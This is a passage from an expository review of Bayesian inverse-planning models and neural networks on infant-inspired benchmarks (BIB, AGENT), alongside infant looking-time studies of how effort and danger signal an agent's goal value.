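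4. It picks a goal using these probabilities and works out what every possible move would cost on the way there.
5. It moves, usually choosing the cheaper options.

For the planning step, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues divide the scene into cells. A straight move costs 1, a diagonal move costs √2, and picking up a key or using it in a lock costs 1. A trip of three straight and two diagonal moves therefore costs about 5.83. Q(s, a) is the negative of the total cost of taking action a in state s and then following the lowest-cost route to the goal, so better moves have a higher Q.

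The last step uses a standard rule for noisy choice:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and the sum runs over every action a′ it could take there. An agent that follows this rule is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it usually picks better actions, and β sets how reliably it does so. At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always taking the most efficient route.

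To take an illustrative case, suppose an agent has two ways to its goal, a direct path that costs 4 and a detour that costs 6. At β = 1, it takes the direct path with probability 0.88. At β = 0.1, the probability is only 0.55, so its route reveals very little about where it wants to go. Only the difference between the costs matters, and paths that cost 14 and 16 would give the same probabilities. (The values of β here are chosen to make the contrast clear. According to the paper's appendix, the model itself considers values from 0.2 to 0.8.)

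### Eight trips to the blue object

The observer sees only the movements and uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal, the preference and β. It infers the preference by counting choices. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the observer starts with a uniform prior over two objects, so that every preference from "always blue" to "always red" is equally likely. Each object then starts with a count of one and gains one every time the agent chooses it. After eight trips to blue, the counts are nine and one, and the probability that the agent will choose blue next is 9/10.

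How much the ninth trip changes the goal probabilities depends on who makes it and where it ends. The table is based on the assumption that the end of the trip leaves no doubt about the goal.

| Ninth trip | Probability of the chosen object before the trip | After the trip | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same agent goes to red | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| The same agent goes to blue | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| A new agent goes to either object | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
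| The same agent goes to red while walls enclose blue | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With these numbers, the planner gets three of BIB's tasks right. On object goals, the switch to red produces a change of 0.9 and the repeat of blue only 0.1. On the new-agent task, the original agent's switch (0.9) is more surprising than the new agent's trip to the same object (0.5). On the blocked goal, the switch causes no surprise when blue is out of reach.

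In the test that could show what IRENE had learned about new agents, the original agent and a new one both go to the original agent's usual object. By the same arithmetic, the planner should be more surprised by the new agent (0.5) than by the original (0.1), because it attributes the preference only to the original agent.

The observer learns about efficiency in a similar way. Suppose she starts undecided between β = 1 and β = 0.1, and the agent takes the direct path from the earlier example eight times. She is now 98% sure that β is 1. If the agent then takes the needless detour, her confidence drops to 92%, a change of about 0.06. If the agent had taken the detour on all eight earlier trips, she would already be almost certain that β is 0.1, and another detour would change nothing worth mentioning. The model can therefore get used to an inefficient agent. (A real trip involves a choice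 at every cell, so it can provide more evidence about β than a single choice between two paths.)

### From surprise to a plausibility rating

A neural network's surprise score on BIB is its prediction error. The planner has no single equivalent, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues combine three measures.

The first measure is the change in the goal probabilities worked out above. At each moment of the test trip, the model compares its current probabilities with those it had at the start and keeps the largest difference. The difference is the total variation, the amount of probability that has moved from some options to others. The second measure does the same for β and rises when an agent moves more or less efficiently than expected from its record.

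The third measure identifies moments that no goal and no likely β can explain well. It compares the log probability of each frame, given all earlier frames, with the log probability of the trial's opening frame. Again, only the largest value counts. Ignoring the opening frame's contribution, a frame with a probability of 0.5 would contribute 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 would contribute 4.61.

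To combine these numbers, the model first puts them on a common scale. It passes each measure x through a logistic function, f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(wx + b)), to get a rating between 0 and 1. The weight w sets how steeply the rating falls as surprise increases, and b sets where the fall happens. The plausibility of the trip is the product of the three ratings. If two ratings are 0.9 and the third is 0.1, the product is 0.08, so one strong surprise makes the whole trip implausible. The model gets a pair right if it gives the expected video the higher plausibility.

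The weights in the appendix have the opposite sign from the one this formula needs. With the printed signs, the most surprising trips would be the most plausible. This must be an error in the write-up, since a program with the same error would have got nearly every pair wrong.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expected that no single measure would be enough, because the goal probabilities cannot change when there is only one object, and β is not very informative when an agent switches objects but always moves efficiently. They deferred testing this, by running the model with each measure alone, to a later version of the paper. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (2025) still cites the 2022 workshop version, so the fuller analysis may never have appeared.

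### Scores beside the best networks

The table gives paired accuracy in per cent. The last column shows the best score among the networks described so far, whether scored by mean or largest error, excluding the altered versions of IRENE.

| BIB test | Main part of the planner involved | Planner | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object goal | Preference over objects | 99.7 | 82.1 (video transformer) |
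| New agent | Separate preference for each agent | 99.2 | 74.9 (IRENE) |
| Blocked goal | Removal of unreachable objects | 99.7 | 89.8 (video transformer) |
| Efficient agent, familiar path now too long | Planning and β | 94.9 | 99.2 (video network) |
| Efficient agent, both trips equally long in time | Planning and β | 97.2 | 100.0 (IRENE) |
| Same detour by an efficient and an inefficient agent | Separate β for each agent | 96.6 | 85.7 (IRENE) |
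| Key, no barrier | Rules for keys and locks | 98.8 | 99.7 (video network) |
| Key, barrier out of the way | Rules for keys and locks | 97.0 | 96.9 (video transformer) |
| Key, barrier blocks the object in one of the two videos | Rules for keys and locks | 99.7 | 83.5 (IRENE) |

The planner averages 98.5% on the three key tests. Its lead is widest where a simple rule such as "go straight to the object" gives the wrong answer. In the last test, for example, both videos show the agent going to the key. The planner treats that trip as part of the most efficient route when the barrier encloses the object, and as wasted effort when it does not. Two of the networks apparently treated the barrier's usual timing as its cause. The planner could not make this error because its programmers had specified what keys do.

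The planner does slightly worse than the best networks on the two plain efficiency tests, where a network needs only to predict short paths. This may be because the planner always allows for some inefficiency, so it may score a slightly wasteful path almost the same as an efficient one. Dividing smooth movement into cells could also hide small differences between paths.

The planner's 96.6% on inefficient agents means that it usually gave a needless detour a higher surprise score when the agent had been efficient before. Gandhi and colleagues wanted machines to show this pattern, though the infant data do not clearly support it.

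### How much of the answer the researchers supplied

One objection to the planner is that, like IRENE, it works from symbolic states instead of pixels, so it doesn't have to find the shapes in a picture or work out which of them is the agent. Stojnić and colleagues raise this as an obstacle to using inverse planners on BIB at all, since a video doesn't label the agents and objects in it.

IRENE's results weaken this objection. IRENE had the same kind of input but scored only 48.5% on object goals, so good input alone does not produce the planner's score. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say their model could work from noisy images if another program first inferred the scene behind each image, and the August 2022 version of their paper mentions a variant that reads 3D scenes. But the scores above come from perfect descriptions, and errors in identifying the objects would presumably lower them.

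A more serious problem is how closely the model's structure follows the benchmark. BIB tests whether an observer ties preferences to agents, and the model has a preference for each agent. In some BIB trials a goal is blocked, and the model has a step that removes blocked goals. In the object-goal task, the answer is built in before the first trial because the model's list of possible goals contains only objects, so the model never has to choose between the ball and the left-hand spot.

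Adding places to the list would not necessarily ruin the score. As in the made-up example that introduced Bayes' rule, any clear initial leaning towards objects gives the right answer. The planner's success shows that such a leaning, combined with ordinary Bayesian learning and planning, is enough to pass the test. It can't show where infants get theirs, or whether a machine could learn it from experience.

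Gandhi and colleagues explicitly allow models to use prior knowledge or training beyond BIB's training episodes, because infants may also arrive at the laboratory with knowledge of agents and objects. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues defend building in preferences, goals and efficiency because people already use these ideas to explain behaviour, which makes the model's conclusions easy to inspect. They acknowledge that someone has to design an approximately correct model of the environment and of how agents act in it. This gets harder as environments become more realistic and goals more complex.

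Bortoletto and colleagues decline to compare IRENE with the planner. They object to the planner's strong assumptions and tailored definition of surprise. They object in particular that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tuned the rating weights on 220 synthetic episodes similar to BIB's test set. A classifier of this sort normally learns from both plausible and implausible examples, and BIB's training set deliberately contains no implausible ones.

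The tuning may have made little difference. Each of the three logistic functions has one weight and one bias, so the tuning set only six numbers, too few to memorize particular scenes. If one video is more surprising than the other on all three measures, any weights with the right sign will put the pair in the right order.

The weights matter when the measures disagree, as they probably do in the new-agent task. In the illustration above, the original agent's switch to red changes the goal probabilities more than the newcomer's trip does (0.9 against 0.5). But the observer knows nothing yet about the newcomer's efficiency, so one direct trip by the newcomer changes her estimate of β by 0.12, compared with 0.01 for the original agent. The goal measure therefore favours the right answer, while the efficiency measure favours the wrong one. Tuning the weights on similar scenes fits the balance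 between them to the test. Rerunning the model with weights fixed in advance would show how much of the 99.2% depends on that tuning.

The refusal to compare is reasonable if the question is which system learns best from BIB's training episodes, because the planner did not learn from them. But the planner's scores are the most informative results available on which assumptions are sufficient to solve the tasks, and setting them aside loses that information.

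### Near-perfect scores and infants' looking times

Stojnić and colleagues gave 11-month-olds six tasks, and the infants showed a reliable effect on only two, object goals and efficient agents. The planner passes both of these and also BIB's tests of new agents, blocked goals and keys. It matches the benchmark's expected answers much better than the infants do, so a model with a near-perfect score does not perform like an infant.

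The mismatch does not make the planner wrong about agents, since the suspected reasons for the infants' null results, such as a distracting newcomer or an unfamiliar key, don't affect a program that reads a list of objects. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the model's inferences as human-like, and the evidence for that on BIB is that they agree with answers the designers drew from earlier infant studies. The full infant results came out only in 2023. A direct comparison would require measuring the planner's surprise on the videos the infants saw, including the pair in which an inefficient agent takes a short path and then a long one.

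On that pair, the planner would probably have only a faint preference. After eight detours, the observer in the illustration gives the direct path a probability of 0.55 and the detour 0.45. The infants' result was inconclusive too, but the planner would be close to indifferent because it can only treat the agent's curved path as noise. A low β describes an agent that wanders at random, whereas BIB's inefficient agent follows a neat curve every time, as if it were going round a wall that isn't there. An adult might conclude that the agent likes the long way round.

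The planner also could not learn to expect reaches to a particular place, as some of Woo and colleagues' 3-month-olds did. If the agent always reaches to the left, where the blue object sits on four trips and the red object on the other four, the planner counts four choices of each object and infers no preference between them.

The modelled agent ignores distance when it chooses its goal. An agent that crosses the whole grid to reach the blue object, passing the red one on the way, adds one count for blue, the same as an agent that starts beside the blue object. Most people would see the long trip as a sign of a stronger preference. Ignoring distance is also why the model needs a separate step to remove unreachable objects. If the agent weighed how much it wanted each object against the effort of getting there, it would never choose one behind solid walls.

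## Inferring how much a goal is worth from the cost paid for it

People, unlike the planner that solved BIB, usually consider an agent's effort when they judge what it wants. Someone who drives an hour to a particular bakery presumably likes its bread more than someone who buys the same loaf downstairs, who may just want breakfast. *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) tested whether infants reason this way too.

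### Reward minus cost

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that people explain actions by assuming that agents weigh rewards against costs. The calculus is "naive" in the sense that people use it without having studied economics. In its simplest form, the agent tries to get as much as it can of a single quantity, utility:

U(A, S) = R(S) − C(A)

R(S) is the reward of reaching a state S, such as standing next to a friend. C(A) is the cost of the action A that leads there, which depends on both the agent and its surroundings. An observer who sees only the action can work backwards with Bayes' rule:

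P(R, C | A) ∝ P(A | R, C) P(R, C)

This is the rule for inferring goals, with rewards and costs in place of the goal.

Suppose an agent accepts a cost of 3 to reach target A but refuses a cost of 5, and accepts a cost of 5 to reach target B but refuses a cost of 7. If staying put has a utility of 0, the agent moves only when the reward exceeds the cost, so A is worth between 3 and 5 and B between 5 and 7. When both targets are on level ground and cost 1 to reach, going to A has a utility of 2 to 4 and going to B has a utility of 4 to 6, so the agent should choose B.

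The same numbers imply that B is worth at most 4 more than A, so the agent should choose A if B costs at least 4 more to reach. If the difference in cost is smaller than that, the earlier choices don't determine which goal the agent should choose.

Agents also make mistakes, which weakens the evidence from any one choice. If A is worth 4 to a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1, the probability that the agent accepts the cost of 3 and refuses the cost of 5 is 0.53. If A is worth 6, the probability is 0.26. One such pair of decisions therefore favours a value of 4 over 6 by only about two to one, but six pairs favour it by about 80 to one.

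The inference can go wrong if the observer and the agent see the costs differently. An agent might value A at 8, more than it values B, but refuse A because it mistook a barrier of 5 for one of 9. The observer would then wrongly rank B above A.

Misjudging an agent's skill matters less when one agent faces one kind of obstacle. If jumping takes the agent only half the effort the observer assumes, A is worth 1.5 to 2.5 and B 2.5 to 3.5, so B is still worth more. Comparisons between agents are less reliable, since an agent that clears a higher barrier for a toy may want the toy more or may just be a better jumper. A refusal is also ambiguous if the agent might be unable to jump that high. If an agent goes to A without having noticed B, its choice is no evidence of which it prefers.

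### Barriers, ramps and gaps

Liu and colleagues' experiments follow the worked example closely. In the first, 10-month-olds watched an animated agent and two other characters that served as its targets. A target jumped and made a noise, the agent turned and set off towards it, and a barrier fell into the agent's path. The agent looked up at the top of the barrier, then either made a positive sound and jumped over, or made a neutral sound and went back.

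For one target, the agent jumped a low barrier and refused a medium one. For the other, it jumped the medium barrier and refused a high one. After six familiarization trials, the agent stood between the targets on level ground, looked at each and approached one. Infants saw it choose each target in turn.

The second experiment replaced the barriers with ramps of different steepness, and the third used gaps of different widths in the ground. Before the familiarization trials in the third experiment, infants saw a ball roll off the edge of each gap and shatter. In the table, the "lower-value" target is the one for which the agent had accepted only the lower cost.

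| Obstacle | Infants | Looking time, lower-value choice | Looking time, higher-value choice | Effect in standard deviations | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | 24 | 28.41 s | 21.79 s | 0.50 | .019 (two-tailed) |
| Ramps | 24 | 30.94 s | 27.05 s | 0.41 | .015 (one-tailed) |
| Gaps | 32 | 23.05 s | 17.47 s | 0.40 | .018 (one-tailed) |

In all three experiments, infants looked longer when the agent chose the target it had made less effort to reach. Across the 80 infants, the difference averaged 5.35 seconds (p < .001). The researchers had not predicted its direction in the first experiment, but they predicted it in the other two and preregistered the third. With two-tailed tests, the p values for the ramp and gap experiments would be about .03 and .04, so no single experiment is very strong evidence, but the agreement among all three is more convincing.

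The design rules out several simpler cues. The agent approached each target equally often and refused each equally often, with the same sounds, so infants couldn't rely on the number of visits or on where the agent seemed happier. All the jumps in an experiment lasted equally long. In the barrier experiment, the agent jumped higher and faster for the higher-value target, but the ramp experiment controlled for distance and speed, and the jumps over gaps were all equally high, so no single feature of the movement explains all three results. Liu and colleagues conclude that infants respond to something more abstract, such as effort, force or work.

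The agent crossed the medium obstacle for one target and refused to cross it for the other. An infant who noticed only this could rank the targets without knowing that a high barrier has a higher cost than a low one. In the worked example, too, the two decisions at a cost of 5 are enough to rank B above A. A version with no shared obstacle would better test whether infants compare costs. For example, the agent could accept a cost of 3 and refuse 4 for one target, and accept 6 and refuse 7 for the other.

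### Does effort stand for value?

An infant who had some idea of effort but none of reward could also pass all three tests, by expecting the agent to return to whatever it had worked hardest for.

To address explanations of this kind, Liu and colleagues compared a full model, which represented abstract costs and rewards, with models that represented only costs or only rewards and models that used particular cues to effort or value. Only the full model accounted for both the new results and earlier ones, including those on object goals and needless detours. A rule that agents return to targets they worked hard to reach doesn't explain why infants expect a straight path once an obstacle is gone.

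However, an infant might have two separate rules, one about which target an agent returns to and another about how it gets there, and together they would probably fit the same results. The argument for a utility calculus is that one equation covers both. Testing it requires a new situation in which the equation and the separate rules make different predictions.

In *Do Infants Think That Agents Choose What's Best?* (Schlingloff, Tatone and colleagues, 2020), 24 infants aged 10 months watched an agent sometimes jump over a high wall for a banana and sometimes over a low wall for an identical banana. At test, both walls and both bananas were present. An observer who assumes that the bananas are equally valuable should expect the low jump, while one who expects the agent to return to the target it worked harder for should expect the high jump.

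The infants showed neither expectation clearly. They looked at the high jump for 29.93 seconds and at the low one for 27.13 seconds (p = .216). A Bayesian analysis gave some support to the first prediction, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 24 new infants. They removed the sound effects, which might have kept drawing infants back to the screen. This time the infants looked longer at the low jump (25.51 seconds) than at the high one (21.01 seconds; p = .29).

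Schlingloff and colleagues suggest one way to reconcile this with the 2017 result. The infants may have inferred that the banana behind the high wall was worth more, because the agent had been willing to jump higher for it, in which case either choice would make sense.

Whether this works depends on the infants' prior. Suppose the high jump takes 5 units of effort, the low jump takes 2, and any reward from 0 to 10 in the same units is equally likely at first. Once the agent has made both jumps, the banana reached by the high jump has an expected value of 7.5 and the other has 6. Subtracting the effort leaves 2.5 and 4, so the observer should still expect the agent to choose the low jump. If the observer assumes that high rewards are rarer than low ones, the difference shrinks, and with an exponential prior it disappears. The 2017 experiments avoided the problem because the agent also refused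 some obstacles, which put an upper limit on what each target could be worth.

Schlingloff and colleagues also tested whether infants take the size of a reward into account. An agent repeatedly chose a banana over a strawberry, or the reverse. At test, it could go to one piece of its usual fruit or to three. If infants expected the agent to prefer more fruit, they should have looked longer when it went to the single piece. They tended to do the opposite, looking for 19.31 seconds when it went to the three pieces and 14.98 seconds when it went to the one (p = .058). They may have done so only because three pieces were new or gave them more to look at.

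Based on these results, Schlingloff and colleagues suggest that 10-month-olds may treat the effort an agent has made as a sign of value but not yet compare the options open to it. On this view, the infants in the 2017 study did infer value, but without the full calculus. Schlingloff and colleagues' study asked infants to predict a choice from costs and rewards they could already see, whereas the 2017 study asked them to infer a reward from choices. It is therefore not a replication, but an observer who had the calculus should be able to do both tasks.

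Slightly older infants do seem to expect an agent to choose the option that takes less effort. In the eye-tracking study *Infants expect an agent to choose a goal that can be reached*, 14- to 16-month-olds looked more towards whichever of two identical goals took less effort to reach, and the researchers ruled out that it was just more eye-catching. *Better Together* reports that 14-month-olds looked longer when an agent used the more effortful of two ways to achieve the same goal (10.33 against 8.07 seconds, p = .018). By the age of five, according to work that Schlingloff and colleagues review, children can consider effort and preference together. If someone picks a cracker over a cookie when both are equally far away, but picks the cookie when it is closer, five-year-olds infer that she prefers crackers but won't go to much trouble for them.

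### Danger without extra effort

Jumping over a deep trench takes no more effort than jumping over a shallow one of the same width, but falling in would be worse. In *Dangerous Ground*, Liu, Pepe and colleagues (2022) used this difference to separate an agent's effort from the value of its goal. For one target, the agent jumped a shallow trench but refused a medium one. For the other, it jumped the medium trench but refused a deep one. All its jumps followed the same path at the same speed, and it never fell.

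At test, with the trenches gone, 32 infants aged 13 months looked longer when the agent chose the target for which it had risked less (24.60 against 21.51 seconds, p = .039). The agent had worked equally hard for both targets, so a rule about effort can't explain this difference. The medium trench appeared with both targets, so the alternative explanation based on shared obstacles could apply here too, but Liu, Pepe and colleagues report further analyses that count against it.

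They also tested whether infants expect agents to avoid danger. When the agent had to cross either a deep or a shallow trench to reach one of two similar targets, thirty 13-month-olds looked longer when it chose the deep one (26.5 versus 21.64 seconds). These infants had first seen a ball shatter at the bottom of the deeper trenches, so they might have learned to connect depth with breakage. A second group of 42 infants, aged 12 to 15 months, instead saw a soft ball that regained its shape, and they also looked longer at the deep jump (22.35 versus 17.55 seconds).

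Infants probably looked longer at the deep jump because they had expected the agent to avoid it. The risk alone doesn't seem to explain their longer looking, since infants in the experiment about value were equally attentive to jumps over trenches of every depth. Infants also don't simply find deep trenches more interesting, because when a star appeared above each trench in turn, the 13-month-olds looked longer at the shallow one.

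The results for 10-month-olds, the age group of the 2017 study, are less clear. In the test of value, 32 infants looked at both choices for almost the same time, 19.51 and 19.15 seconds (p = .202). When the agent had to choose between a deep and a shallow trench, one group looked longer at the deep jump, but a second group, tested online, did not.

The test of value used a different kind of cost, so it is not a failed replication of the 2017 result. It also doesn't show that 10-month-olds are worse at this task, because their looking pattern did not differ significantly from that of the 13-month-olds (p = .422) or from that of the infants who had watched jumps over gaps of different widths in 2017 (p = .149). By a rough calculation, even if depth had as large an effect as the 2017 obstacles did on average, a test with a sample of 32 would fail to detect it about one time in five. The evidence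 for an age difference is better for avoiding danger, where the combined groups younger and older than 12 months did differ (p = .015).

This work suggests another interpretation of the 2017 experiment with gaps. In a pilot study, nineteen adults who rated the animations thought that wider gaps took more effort and made the agent more likely to fail. Infants in the earlier experiment may therefore have responded to the risk as well as the effort. Either would count as a cost in the calculus, but it is harder to conclude that infants were tracking physical work.

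Liu, Pepe and colleagues describe two ways to add danger to the equation. One simply subtracts a further penalty for dangerous actions. The other considers everything that might happen and weighs each outcome by its probability:

U(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ | A) R(Sᵢ) − C(A)

Suppose that a target is worth 10, the jump costs 3 and the agent has a one in ten chance of falling. If a fall into the deep trench is worth −20, the utility of the jump is (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 20) − 3 = 4. If a fall into the shallow trench is worth only −2, the utility is 5.8. An infant reasoning this way would have to imagine falls that never happen. The looking times fit both versions of the equation.

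It is also unclear where infants' sense of danger comes from. Many children begin to stand and walk between 10 and 15 months, and Liu, Pepe and colleagues suggest that these children may learn that drops are bad from their own experience or from their caregivers' reactions. Effort needs a different explanation, because the infants in the 2017 study couldn't yet perform the jumps and climbs they watched. They may have relied on how exertion feels in simpler actions, such as lifting an arm, or on an early understanding of forces.

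Effort and value are also hard to separate in studies of social judgement. *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* offers two explanations for its main result. Toddlers may prefer these helpers because the task was difficult, or they may reason, as the 10-month-olds in the 2017 study seem to have done, that someone who tries to climb a steep hill must badly want to reach the top, and so gains more from the help.

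### What adults infer from an astronaut's route

Infants' looking times indicate at most which target they take to be worth more. Adults can give numerical ratings, which allow a stricter test of the calculus. In the astronaut task, adults see an astronaut's route across a planet with different kinds of terrain and packages the astronaut can collect. They then rate how costly each terrain is for this astronaut and how rewarding each package is.

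Judgements of what a package is worth and what the terrain costs to cross depend on each other. Suppose the direct way to the base crosses two squares of mud, and the astronaut walks around it over five squares of sand. A square of mud must then cost more than two and a half times as much as a square of sand. If the astronaut later crosses two squares of mud each way to fetch a red package, that package must be worth more than ten squares of sand. A blue package left in the mud is harder to interpret, because the astronaut may not want it at all or may want it too little to cross the mud. Seeing whether the astronaut picks up a blue package while passing it on sand would help to tell which.

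Earlier models of goal inference usually fixed the costs in advance and inferred only the goal. The conference paper *The naïve utility calculus: Joint inferences about the costs and rewards of actions* argues that people infer more than this about others, and introduces a Bayesian model that infers costs and rewards together. Jara-Ettinger, Schulz and Tenenbaum developed the theory further in *The Naïve Utility Calculus as a unified, quantitative framework for action understanding* (2020). Their model distinguishes desires, goals and intentions. For example, an astronaut may desire a package without ever making it a goal. These distinctions let the model interpret scenes with several objects and trips.

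The 2020 paper reports that the model predicts people's inferences about costs and rewards with quantitative accuracy. This supports the calculus as a description of adult judgement more directly than the infant studies can, although people could reach similar ratings by a quicker method than Bayes' rule. It doesn't show that infants make the same calculation, since adults have had decades to learn what effort usually indicates about desire. Researchers have since adapted the infants' barriers and ramps for a machine benchmark called AGENT, and the astronaut task to test vision-language models.

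## Adults, an inverse planner and a neural network on the AGENT benchmark

Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021) released AGENT, another benchmark inspired by infant studies, on 24 February 2021, a day after BIB first appeared online. The name stands for Action, Goal, Efficiency, coNstraint and uTility. Four of AGENT's nine designers had also run the 2017 infant experiments with barriers, ramps and gaps.

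### Four scenarios in three dimensions

AGENT's videos are 3D animations in which an agent navigates walls, ramps, platforms, chasms, bridges and doors on its way to coloured objects. The trials fall into four scenarios.

| Scenario | Familiarization | Expected outcome | Surprising outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal preferences | The agent goes to one of two objects | It goes to that object again | It goes to the other object |
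| Action efficiency | The agent gets past an obstacle to reach an object | It takes the best path for the new layout | It repeats the old path, which is now wasteful or passes through something solid |
| Unobserved constraints | The agent takes an efficient path to an object | It takes an indirect path, and a falling screen reveals an obstacle that explains it | The screen falls and reveals nothing that explains the path |
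| Cost-reward trade-offs | The agent accepts some obstacles and refuses others for each of two objects | It goes to the object it did more to reach | It goes to the other object |

The unobserved-constraints scenario, which has no equivalent in BIB, reverses the usual efficiency test. The observer must assume the agent is efficient and infer from its path what is behind the screen.

Each scenario has several versions, which Shu and colleagues call trial types, with thirteen across all the scenarios. The variety helps reveal when a model relies on a simple rule. Five of the types test efficiency. In four of these, the obstacle at test is gone, out of the way, smaller or of a different kind, so the old path is wasteful. In the fifth, the old path would take the agent through a solid obstacle. A model that always predicts the straightest line would do well on the first four types and badly on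 the fifth.

AGENT has 3,360 trials: 1,920 for training, 480 for validation and 960 for testing. As in BIB, the training trials all end in the expected way. The paper lists 8,400 videos and the researchers' conference poster lists 9,240, probably because the two test videos in a pair share their familiarization videos and the poster total includes those twice. Most trials have one familiarization video, while BIB trials have eight, so the observer often has to judge an agent's preference from a single trip.

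### The cost-reward scenario

A cost-reward trial has four familiarization videos. In two of them, the agent gets past an obstacle of medium difficulty, such as a wall of medium height, to reach the object it values more, but gives up at a hard obstacle. In the other two, it gets past an easy obstacle to reach the less valued object, but gives up at a medium obstacle. At test, both objects are present and the agent goes to one of them. In one trial type the two objects are equally hard to reach, and in the other the more valued object is easier to reach.

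As in the infant study, an observer needs to work out only which object the agent values more. The preferred object is never harder to reach than the other, so the agent should choose it whatever the exact values are. In trials where the preferred object is also easier to reach, an observer could predict the choice from ease of reach alone, without using the familiarization videos.

Despite the scenario's name, the agent never faces a real trade-off at test. A trial could add one by making the preferred object so much harder to reach that the agent should settle for the other. An observer who had only ranked the objects would then predict the wrong choice, so this would be a much better test of whether a machine can infer how strongly an agent wants something.

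### Scoring adults and machines alike

Adults watched AGENT's videos and rated how surprising they found them. The models produce surprise ratings too, and Shu and colleagues score both in the same way:

accuracy = [1 / (N₊ × N₋)] × Σ 1(r₊ > r₋)

N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of surprising and expected test videos that share a familiarization, and r₊ and r₋ are their ratings. For every pair of one surprising and one expected video, the sum adds 1 if the surprising one has the higher rating. With one video of each kind, this is the paired accuracy used for BIB.

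Adults scored 91% overall. They did worst on cost-reward trade-offs, at 87%. In that scenario, they scored 82% when the objects were equally hard to reach and 91% when the preferred one was easier to reach. So adults mostly share the designers' expectations, though less so on trials that depend entirely on inferred value. Shu and colleagues didn't show the animations to infants, so infants' responses are known only from older studies with different displays.

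### BIPaCK, a planner with a physics engine

The first of the two models is BIPaCK (Bayesian Inverse Planning and Core Knowledge). Psychologists use "core knowledge" to mean the basic understanding of objects and agents that infants may have from very early on. BIPaCK's programmers built in a version of this knowledge as a planner and a physics engine, which calculates how things move and collide.

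1. It receives a 3D description of the scene, including where the agent, objects and obstacles are and how large they are, and rebuilds the scene in the physics engine.
2. It considers many possible agents, which differ in how much they want each object and how much they mind effort.
3. For each possible agent, the planner finds the path with the best balance of reward and cost. The physics engine determines which movements are possible and how much effort they take.
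4. It compares these paths with the familiarization videos and gives more weight to the possible agents whose paths match.
5. It lets the weighted agents loose in the test scene. The surprise rating is the average distance between their paths and the path in the test video.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that after familiarization 90% of the weight is on agents that would go to a cone and 10% is on agents that would go to a ball, and that the two paths are 4 units apart on average. A trip to the ball then has a surprise rating of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and a trip to the cone has a rating of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4.

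Unlike the planner that solved BIB, BIPaCK takes effort into account when it models an agent's choice of object.

### ToMnet-G, a network with a graph

The second model, ToMnet-G, is a version of ToMnet, the network that learns to predict agents' behavior by observing them. Like the first model, it receives a description of the scene instead of pixels. Each frame becomes a graph whose nodes are the agent, the objects and the obstacles, with the agent linked to every other node. A graph neural network processes each frame, a recurrent network processes the frames of each familiarization video in order, and ToMnet-G pools the results into one description of the agent.

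It then predicts the agent's whole path from the opening state of the test video, one small movement at a time, with each prediction starting from the position the last one produced. The surprise rating depends on how far this path is from the one in the video.

Unlike ToMnet-G, BIB's behavioural-cloning networks receive the agent's real position before every prediction. If the agent sets off towards the wrong toy, such a network's prediction error may rise briefly and then fall as the network adjusts. ToMnet-G doesn't receive these updates, so if it predicts the wrong goal, its error keeps growing. But it predicts only one path. When it can't determine whether the agent will go left or right, that path may end up somewhere in the middle, and a trivial difference then decides which video gets the higher rating.

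### Scores with full and reduced training

Shu and colleagues first trained both models on every trial type. They then left one type at a time out of training and tested the models on that type, and afterwards did the same with whole scenarios. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Scenario | Adults | BIPaCK, full training | ToMnet-G, full training | ToMnet-G, type left out | ToMnet-G, scenario left out |
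|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal preferences | 95 | 99 | 84 | 75 | 71 |
| Action efficiency | 91 | 97 | 98 | 66 | 65 |
| Unobserved constraints | 92 | 90 | 89 | 69 | 73 |
| Cost-reward trade-offs | 87 | 95 | 89 | 48 | 75 |
| Overall | 91 | 96 | 90 | 65 | 71 |

With full training, ToMnet-G scores within a point of the adults, but its overall score falls by 25 points when a type is left out of training and by 19 when a scenario is left out. BIPaCK's score falls by only two points in each case, to 94%. Without these two tests, one could have concluded from Shu and colleagues' results that a network can learn adult-like goal attribution from fewer than 2,000 examples.

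### Shortcuts behind the drop

Even with full training, ToMnet-G's accuracy on goal preferences, 84% overall, depended on how easy the objects were to reach. When the preferred object was easier to reach at test, the model scored 100%. When both objects were equally easy to reach, it scored 57% in one trial type and 67% in another. A network that expected agents to go to whatever is easier to reach would score about the same. BIB's recurrent networks similarly tended to favor the nearer object.

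The efficiency trials with a solid obstacle give the clearest example. After training without this type, ToMnet-G got about 5% of pairs right, which is too far below chance to be guessing. It almost always rated the possible path as more surprising than the path through the obstacle. In the other four efficiency types, the agent's way becomes easier between familiarization and test, so a network could learn that agents take a more direct path the second time. That pattern holds throughout the reduced training but fails in the held-out type, where the direct path is impossible.

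When the cost-reward scenario was left out of its training, ToMnet-G scored 95% on cost-reward trials where the preferred object was easier to reach and 55% on those where both objects were equally easy to reach. It transferred a bias toward the easier option from the other scenarios, but not the ability to infer how much an agent values an object from the effort the agent makes to reach it.

The scores are odder when only one of the two cost-reward types was missing from training. ToMnet-G then scored 48% on whichever type was missing. On trials where the preferred object was easier to reach, it did far worse after training on the other type, where both objects were equally easy to reach, than after training on no cost-reward trials at all. Perhaps that training taught it to ignore ease of reach, which never predicts the agent's choice in those trials, without teaching it anything that worked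 on the new type. Related training had also made IRENE worse at BIB's key task.

ToMnet-G did reach 82% on the equal-cost trials with full training, the same as adults, so it can learn to rank two objects by what the agent did for them if it trains on trials of that kind. A simple rule would be enough for this, such as expecting agents to return to the object they jumped higher for. The held-out tests show that whatever it learned was specific to the trial types it trained on.

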